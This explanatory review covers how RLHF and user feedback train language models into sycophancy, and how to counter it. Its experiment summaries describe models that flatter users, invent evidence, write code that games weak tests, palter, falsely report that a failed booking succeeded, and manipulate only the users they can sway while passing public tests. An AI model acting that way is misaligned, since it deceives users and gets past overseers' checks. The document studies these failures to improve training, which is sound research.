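| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
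| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested factual claims | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The gap is the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less. Leaving out ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless, because the gap was often largest where the user was right. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the chosen answers were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to agree when they shouldn't have, and in Community Alignment there was almost no difference.

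This evidence weakens the simple claim that critics reward flattery. But the Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims shows that the preference for flattery can be strong in particular cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a collection in which agreement is mostly right may still teach a model that agreeing with users earns reward in general.

### How people rate agreeable assistants

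Users rate whole conversations as well as choosing between answers, and experiments suggest that agreement raises those ratings too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds.

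In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They were also more convinced that they had been in the right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier study in which participants rated sycophantic models as less biased. Cheng and colleagues' experiments concern advice rather than facts, so they can't show how people would rate a factual error, such as a wrong date.

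Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, came closer to that question by measuring one model's accuracy and popularity under different instructions. They instructed an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first and hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. They instructed two sycophantic versions to support the user's views, one mildly and one strongly, and gave a baseline version no special instructions. On TruthfulQA, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a different answer, the objective version finished with 81.9% of its answers correct, the baseline 59.6%, and the sycophantic versions 44.7% and 8.7%. On the neutral questions of MMLU-Pro, all four scored 53% or 54%.

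The researchers then had 200 people each talk to one of the four versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On average, participants rated the objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 against 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 against 4.41). Training on these ratings would push the model away from the version that best resisted pressure to change correct answers.

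However, the participants never rated the answers used to measure accuracy, so the study doesn't show that they preferred false statements. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement.

More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline, which already endorsed users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% would be neutral. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants generally found supportive but balanced replies the warmest, and openly flattering ones less warm. But a balanced, friendly reply that accepts the year 1867 is still wrong, and its error is probably harder to notice than an obvious compliment.

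### How training strengthens the preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when a developer trains on such preferences. As explained earlier, ideal RLHF multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(β × reward) and then rescales the results by Z. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, exp(β × reward)) / Z

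Cov is the covariance over the starting model's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers have a higher exp(β × reward), on average, than the others. The same formula holds for any other behaviour g marks, such as a confident tone. Training makes a behaviour more common if the starting model's answers that show it tend to get higher rewards than those that don't.

When β is small, the formula simplifies to

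change ≈ β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers. The term in the last brackets is the mean gap. If it is positive, light training makes the model more sycophantic. If it is negative, light training makes the model less so.

Suppose critics comparing answers to false-belief prompts choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the agreeing answer scores log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, higher than the correction. At β = 1, training multiplies the weight of agreeing answers by 1.5, which raises their share to 0.3 × 1.5 / (0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7), or 39%. The simplified formula gives a rise of 8.5 percentage points, close to the exact 9.1. At β = 5, the multiplier is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the model agrees 76% of the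 time.

| Optimisation pressure | Critics prefer agreement 60 to 40 | Critics prefer agreement 56 to 44 | Critics prefer correction 60 to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| β = 1 | 39% | 35% | 22% |
| β = 2 | 49% | 41% | 16% |
| β = 5 | 76% | 59% | 5% |

Each column gives the share of answers that agree with the false belief. At β = 5, the model agrees more often than the critics preferred agreement. Even a weak preference of 56 to 44, about as large as the biggest effect of any single feature in Sharma and colleagues' analysis, would almost double the share of agreeing answers.

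A developer could easily miss this. Suppose false-belief prompts make up a tenth of a test, and every answer to them that doesn't agree with the user is correct. Suppose also that the same training raises accuracy on the other prompts from 70% to 85%.

| Prompts | Share of the test | Accuracy before training | Accuracy at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief | 10% | 70% | 24% |
| Other | 90% | 70% | 85% |
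| All | 100% | 70% | 79% |

Overall accuracy rises by 9 points even though the model now gets most of the false-belief prompts wrong. Accuracy would fall only if those prompts made up more than about 24% of the test. A test of neutral questions, like MMLU-Pro, would not reveal the problem.

As the p × (1 − p) term implies, the damage is smaller if the model rarely agreed with the false belief before training. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree about 7% of the time after training at β = 5.

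### From biased comparisons to a biased score

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in average reward back to one kind of comparison, in which one answer agrees with the user's belief and the other corrects it. If P is the chance that critics choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, the bias in their feedback is

B = average of log(P / (1 − P))

If the critics' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, B equals the mean gap, which is 0.41 in the 60 to 40 example. If they don't, a positive B still produces a positive gap as long as B is large enough compared with the reward model's errors.

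If critics approve of answers that give 1867 to users who believe 1867 and 1859 to users who believe 1859, the reward model can learn to favour agreement whatever the user believes. Collecting prompts from people with opposing beliefs therefore won't remove this bias.

Counting how often critics choose agreement isn't enough either. Suppose nine-tenths of the agreeing answers sound sensible and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers still win 54% of these comparisons, but B is −0.09 because the absurd answers lose by such large margins. Very light training would make agreement slightly rarer, but training at β = 1 would almost eliminate the absurd answers and raise the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 37%. The mean gap can therefore give the wrong direction when training is strong. Shapira and colleagues show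 that rare answers with very high scores can also reverse the effect.

### Tests on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which Sharma's team had added pressure from a user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer but said they weren't sure. In others, the user objected to the model's first answer and asked, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to stick to the facts. The researchers scored these answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

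On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score, and on the rest the correction did. The proportion where agreement scored higher was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many weights as the smallest. It was slightly higher when users challenged the model's first answer.

The instructions to support a user may also have made answers sound warmer or more confident. The researchers didn't control for this or for length, so some of the measured preference may be for an encouraging tone. A few questions had no factual answer, including one about the assistant's favourite colour. The reward models had at most seven billion weights, and companies often use much larger ones.

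In a second test, the researchers checked whether the scores predicted how a model's behaviour would change. They divided the prompts by which kind of answer had scored higher on average. A different model then wrote several answers to each prompt, and one of the reward models picked the best. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. This matches the theory, but it is less surprising because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers.

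The researchers also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. Reinforcement learning is closer to what developers do than picking the best of several answers, but the researchers compared only one pair of models. Companies' accounts, such as OpenAI's report on the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025, are consistent with the theory but don't isolate the cause.

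### When the person who asked also judges the answer

Critics might favour agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief, or because they share the belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters much, the bias will be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who writes a prompt based on a misconception holds it, while an independent trainer may not.

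Suppose a fifth of people believe the canal opened in 1867. Those who do choose the answer that agrees with this belief 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent trainers drawn from the same population would choose that answer in 40% of comparisons (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3), but the users who asked the question, who hold the belief, would choose it in 80%. If the model starts by agreeing 30% of the time, then at β = 1 training on the trainers' choices would lower that rate to 22%, and training on the users' choices would raise it to 63%.

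The conjecture matters for a released assistant because the person who asked the question also gives the thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nobody has tested it directly, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results don't settle it. Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, had by far the largest gap on invalid moral claims, but HH-RLHF, where paid crowdworkers acted as users, had a larger gap overall. The collections also differ in their topics, answers and instructions. A proper test would have the prompt writers and independent trainers judge the same pairs of answers.

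### When the score rises and quality falls

The 60 to 40 example assumes that the reward model records the critics' preferences perfectly. Shapira and colleagues assume the same in their theory, which supposes unlimited comparisons and training that reaches the ideal solution. Real reward models add errors of their own, and training that exploits those errors leads to reward overoptimisation, in which scores keep rising while answers get worse.

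Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without human critics. They treated the scores of one fixed reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained a second reward model to imitate it, then optimised an assistant against the imitation. This let them measure both the score a developer would see and the gold score the developer would want to raise.

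The gold score rose at first and then declined. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gold score peaks at a KL divergence of about 7 and is back where it started at about 55. The familiar KL penalty didn't solve the problem. It raised the imitation's score at a given divergence but brought no measurable improvement in the gold score.

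*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but each round helps less than the last.

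Training can raise a model's reward without ever improving its answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose training rewarded surface features such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the average reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while a separate measure of true reward stayed close to zero, so a developer tracking only the average reward would have thought the model was steadily improving.

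An imperfect reward model does not always cause a decline either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. Errors matter when they correlate with a behaviour that training can increase, which is also the condition in Shapira and colleagues' theorem.

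Sycophancy and overoptimisation therefore need different remedies. More comparisons can help a reward model predict critics' preferences more accurately. But if critics prefer agreement 60% of the time, a more accurate model will reproduce that preference more closely. Gao and colleagues' experiment could not detect this problem because it treated the gold model's judgement as correct by definition.

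### When critics reward corrections

The same training reduces sycophancy if critics reliably favour corrections. In the table above, a 60 to 40 preference for corrections cuts the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 5% at β = 5, which raises accuracy on false-belief prompts from 70% to 95%.

Sharma and colleagues found that using the Claude 2 reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to give warmer feedback on work that the user liked. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably also contributed.

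A reward model that usually scores truthful answers higher can still select many wrong ones. The researchers instructed a model to flatter users, had it write 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and used the Claude 2 reward model to choose one for each. About 75% of the chosen answers were sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%, because the model had written no truthful answers for some misconceptions.

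## Experiments and incidents in which models learned to please

If training rewards agreement, critics may approve more of a model's answers even though no more of them are correct. To detect this, researchers need questions with known answers and critics who judge the model's replies without seeing those answers. Developers rarely have both for a released product, so the clearest measurements come from experiments with small models. Few accuracy figures are available for the cases that affected the most people.

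### Approval and accuracy before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran this kind of test on two tasks, using models with about seven billion weights. In the first, the model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Several readers with no time limit had already determined the right answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test the dataset included for that problem (34 on average).

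The researchers trained the story model twice, once with a reward model that had learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments and once with one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for them, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program.

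People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each story question and could consult the full text. Ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
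|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate after | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved before | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved after | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators misjudged more than half of the trained model's answers, which is worse than chance.

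Evaluators used the full three minutes on stories for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. Their explanations suggest the answers had become harder to fault. The trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often.

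### A dispute over what the models could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found that it cut each story given to the story model to 482 tokens, although the average story had about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without any of the story. The story model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't recognise it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the story model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

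They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the story therefore explains most of the gain, but the newer model or the reasoning step may explain why accuracy stopped falling.

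The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The training program truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programs.

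In that version, the original researchers reply that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The critics object that the paper mentions neither choice.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Their best model still got 28% of questions wrong, and people may have found those wrong answers more convincing than before. Given these results, the original experiment is still good evidence that when a reward can't depend on the facts, training can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate, and that people then approve more of its errors. But it is weak evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the relevant text. Users who ask an assistant for a date they don't know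 are closer to the first situation.

### Claims that stop following the facts

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping assistant that had product information the customer lacked. The customer could see only the prices and asked for a product with a particular feature, such as 5G. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest item had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left the question open. The researchers compared the claims a small Llama model made before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

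| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature, before | Claimed the feature, after | Correct, before | Correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |

In the last row, the correct response is to say that the feature is uncertain. The three kinds of scenario were equally common, so overall accuracy fell from about 71% to 44%. Yet a test of only products with the feature would have shown accuracy rising by 10 points. Over the same training, the share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%.

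The paper takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that disregards whether it is true. To measure this, the researchers asked the model directly, in multiple-choice form, whether a statement was true, and recorded the probability it gave. They then calculated

index = 1 − |correlation between that probability and the claim made to the customer|

The index is 0 when the claims follow the probabilities exactly, or reverse them exactly as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when the two are unrelated. Training raised it by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the model's claims to customers depend less on information it could still give when asked directly, without making it much more confused about the products.

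Some of the misleading answers were literally true, which the paper calls "paltering." An example is praising a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its high risks. Paltering became 57.8% more common in the shopping task, and the associated harm, measured by how much worse customers' purchases were, nearly doubled. A grader that checks answers claim by claim, as OpenAI's does, could mark every sentence in such an answer as true.

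The figures for misleading language are less reliable than those in the table because they depend on a model's judgement of style. People hardly agreed with each other when they judged style, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios outside the shopping task, the increases were also much smaller, at 8 to 10%.

### When only a few users can be swayed

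Unlike the shopping assistant, which treated all its customers alike, an assistant that knows something about each user could learn to mislead only those who reward it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. The simulated users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice on risky decisions or raised political questions. They rated the replies, and the researchers trained a small Llama model on the ratings over several rounds.

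The booking task is the most relevant to accuracy. The booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see, and they tended to give bad ratings when the assistant told them about it. After training, the assistant often said that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In the other settings, it learned to endorse users' opinions, however extreme, and to encourage harmful choices. These changes appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already undergone safety training.

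In those experiments every user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then had only 2% of users in the personal-problems setting do so. The model learned to recognise these users from background details in the conversation and gave them harmful replies, while still treating the other 98% appropriately. This happened even when the background details didn't describe them as gullible.

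An average score can hide such a change. If accuracy stayed at 90% for 98% of users and fell to 10% for the rest, overall accuracy would be 88.4%, a drop of 1.6 points, which is within the usual margin of error for a test of 1,000 questions. The researchers ran public tests of sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models and often found no increase. With 2% of users susceptible, the scores were the same as before training. A model used as a judge could recognise the blatant cases in the training conversations but often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

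No real users took part, and the researchers wrote the instructions that rewarded bad behaviour. The study therefore shows that ordinary training methods can produce a model that finds and exploits a weakness in feedback, but it can't show how many people have that weakness. Williams and colleagues expect paid trainers to be harder to exploit individually, because a model usually has no information about the trainer who will judge it. Carroll, who also worked on the critique of the story experiment, makes the same distinction there between trainers' feedback and users' feedback.

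### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, the company saw that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

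A few days later, OpenAI published an early assessment of the cause. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

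A small change in the signals' weights can have a large effect. In the invented example below, the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreeing answer, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.8 points below. The model initially agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time. Under strong optimisation pressure (β = 5), training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(5 × combined score) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

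| Weight on the primary signal | Weight on thumbs ratings | Correction's lead | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +0.82 | Under 1% |
| 50% | 50% | +0.10 | 21% |
| 40% | 60% | −0.08 | 39% |

In the middle row, training still makes agreement rarer than it was at the start, but moving another tenth of the weight to the thumbs ratings makes it more common.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they mostly described a change in tone and did not call it sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable results and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described this as the wrong call.

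OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the withdrawal, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the live tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy to its pre-release tests.

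Neither account gives a factual error rate for the withdrawn version, so it is unclear whether the model also got more facts wrong. The episode does show that a developer can see improvement in every measure it chose and still release a model that is worse by the developer's own standards. Because several changes went out together, the episode can't show how much of the harm came from the thumbs ratings alone.

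### Training Meta's assistant on hearts

Meta tested the effect of a single feedback signal more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The signal was the heart emoji, or "Love Reaction", that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week.

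Researchers trained a reward model on a million conversations to predict which messages would get a heart reaction. They then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. All three used the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

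| | No hearts reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages | About 1,000 | About 1,097 | About 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers on safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains were 9.7% and 28%. The smaller gain is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' comparisons, fell by 16% in the version that gave hearts the most weight.

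The rise in farewells shows how the model got its extra hearts. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Answers also became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed, so the extra hearts didn't come from longer answers. The biggest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

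Hearts partly reflected accuracy, because users also gave them to factual answers they thought were correct. But Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and considered it useful mainly for tone and style. It still predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts once users tried the model. A developer could easily mistake a score that predicts approval this well for a measure of quality, and Han and colleagues recommend using it only alongside separate checks, including one for factuality. The metrics they report for the three versions don't include factual accuracy, so the falling helpfulness score is the closest evidence of a downside.

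Dong and colleagues, by contrast, trained a code-suggestion tool on programmers' finished code. They argue that these users are accountable for the outcome, so they have a reason to fix a bad suggestion instead of just reacting to its tone. That should make the training signal depend more on whether the code works, although the higher acceptance rate still measures approval.

### Which measures failed to warn

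| Case | Critics | What they could check | Measure that failed to warn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories and programs | Experienced readers and programming students | The full story for three minutes, or the program for ten | Human approval |
| Shopping assistant | Evaluators rating their satisfaction | Prices, but no other features | Satisfaction ratings |
| Simulated users | Language models playing users | The conversation, but not the booking tool | Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity |
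| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | What they knew or chose to look up | Offline tests and a small live test |
| Meta AI | Chatbot users | What they knew or chose to look up | Predicted and actual hearts |

In most of these cases, the misleading measure recorded much the same reaction that training had rewarded. A live test that counts thumbs-up ratings can't show that a model has learned to get them by flattering users. The useful warnings came from checks outside the reward: the answer keys in the story and programming tasks, the product information in the shopping task, OpenAI's testers who felt uneasy, and the people at Meta who read the replies and noticed the farewells.

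The experiment with simulated users is the exception, because the public tests weren't used in training. The tests missed the behavior the model had learned because they didn't include the kind of user and conversation that triggered it. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting answers to the training prompts, which only the developer can do.

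## Ways to make feedback reward correct answers

Checks that were not part of the reward identified the models that had learned to please people, but only after training. Developers can use such checks during training by verifying users' claims, helping critics find errors or changing what the reward measures. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from small models or from tests outside a full training loop.

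### Checking complaints before training on them

A developer can treat a user's objection as a reason to check an answer rather than as proof that the answer is wrong. If a user objects that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, someone who took no part in the conversation looks up the date, and only the verified answer enters the training data.

In the earlier invented example, users objected to 280 wrong answers and 90 correct ones. If an independent checker settles 95% of these disputes correctly, it will accept 266 of the 280 valid corrections but only four or five of the 90 mistaken ones. The check matters even more for the later, better version, whose users objected to 28 wrong answers and 99 correct ones. Training only on the corrections the checker accepts would fix about 27 answers and spoil about five, while training on all of them would spoil far more than it fixed.

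Flags also help a checker find errors faster. In the same example, 76% of the flagged answers were wrong, compared with 9.8% of the others, so a checker who starts with the flagged answers finds nearly eight times as many errors per answer checked. But those flags cover only 280 of the version's 10,000 errors. To find others, the developer has to check a random sample of unflagged answers.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people favour agreement most when they judge answers to their own questions. This is untested, but if it is right, the checker should be independent of the user. Independence doesn't help when the checker shares the user's misconception, but a reliable source can help if the checker has time to read it.

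Using a model as the checker is cheaper, but the user's claim can sway it too. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took multiple-choice questions that four current models had answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often switched to that option. The claim swayed them about as much whether the prompt said that the user or only a private fact-checker would see the answer. It swayed them far more when it was attributed to an expert or a reference work than when it was attributed to the user. A developer should therefore ask the checking model when the canal opened without mentioning what the user said, then compare the two answers.

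### Critic models that help people find errors

People can check answers faster if a critic model first points out possible errors. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT with RLHF to critique code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, report that on code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that trainers had rated "flawless", even though most of that data wasn't code.

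The critic models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead a person to change code that already worked. Teams of a person and a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The 63% figure measures preference, so, like other comparisons, it may favor a convincing account of an imaginary bug.

Current models are much better at finding simple errors. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026), engineers at Boston University gave thirteen models worked solutions to problems about trusses, the triangulated frames that hold up roofs and bridges. Each solution contained one deliberate mistake, and a simulated student asked, "Is my work correct?" The models said the work was wrong and named the faulty step in 90% to 100% of cases. Real homework would be harder to check, because the test used only two kinds of mistake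 and nearly always put them in the first or second step.

The same models invented errors when the question assumed there was one. The engineers also provided correct solutions and had the student insist that the solutions were wrong and ask, "Where's the mistake?" The worst of the thirteen models confirmed the correct work only 46.5% of the time. A developer who tells a critic model to find the mistake in every answer may get similar results, so the instruction should allow for answers without mistakes.

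As with model graders, false alarms become a bigger problem as the assistant improves. If 1% of the assistant's claims are false, a critic model might catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 3% of the true ones. A person who trusts that critic model will change almost four true claims for every false one.

### Rewards that a program can verify

Developers can check some answers with a program instead of relying on a critic's opinion. The program can compare a maths answer with a known solution, run code against tests or check a formal proof. Researchers call training on such results reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

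Kara and Ersoy describe a common version, in which the model attempts each question several times. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The training program then compares the attempts with one another:

signal = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If three of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct attempt gets a signal of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77, so training makes the correct ones more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. When a model has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly, its eight attempts include both right and wrong answers 98% of the time. When the chance is 1%, this happens only 8% of the time. Like training on comparisons, this method mostly raises the likelihood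 of answers that the model can already produce.

Flattering the user doesn't increase the reward here, because the program doesn't respond to tone. But a weak check can reward wrong answers. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for instance, learned to pass simple tests with faulty code. Similarly, a grader that looks up the canal's opening date will reward 1867 if it retrieves a page with that mistake, and models tend to trust such pages. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found that the official result of a lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources they tested, even though its answer was false.

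A program can't check the answers to many of the questions people ask an assistant. A lawyer may need a week to check whether a summary of a contract leaves out anything important, and no test can settle whether advice to a grieving friend was good. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate both on questions whose answers a program can check and on those it can't. If 30% of questions are checkable and a developer halves the error rate on those, the overall rate falls to 8.5%, assuming the other questions don't improve. It would fall further if better recall or reasoning carried over to the other questions.

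### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Where a developer still has to rely on critics' preferences, it can try to remove the part of the reward that comes from agreement. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty applies only to false-belief prompts, and its size is

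λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its other answers.

In the earlier example, critics preferred agreement to correction 60 to 40, so agreeing answers scored 0.405 higher. With a single score for each kind of answer, m₁ / m₀ is exp(β × 0.405), and the formula gives λ = 0.405 at any optimisation pressure. This penalty exactly cancels the gap, so the share of agreeing answers stays at its initial 30%. The table shows what happens at β = 5 if the developer sets the wrong penalty.

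| Penalty | Agreeing answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.405 | 30% |
| 0.6 | 14% |

Subtracting the gap between average scores doesn't always work. In the earlier example where a tenth of the agreeing answers were absurd, a developer who looked only at averages would see no need for a penalty, even though training at β = 1 made agreement more common. The formula gives a penalty of 0.30 because it accounts for how strongly training rewards the sensible answers.

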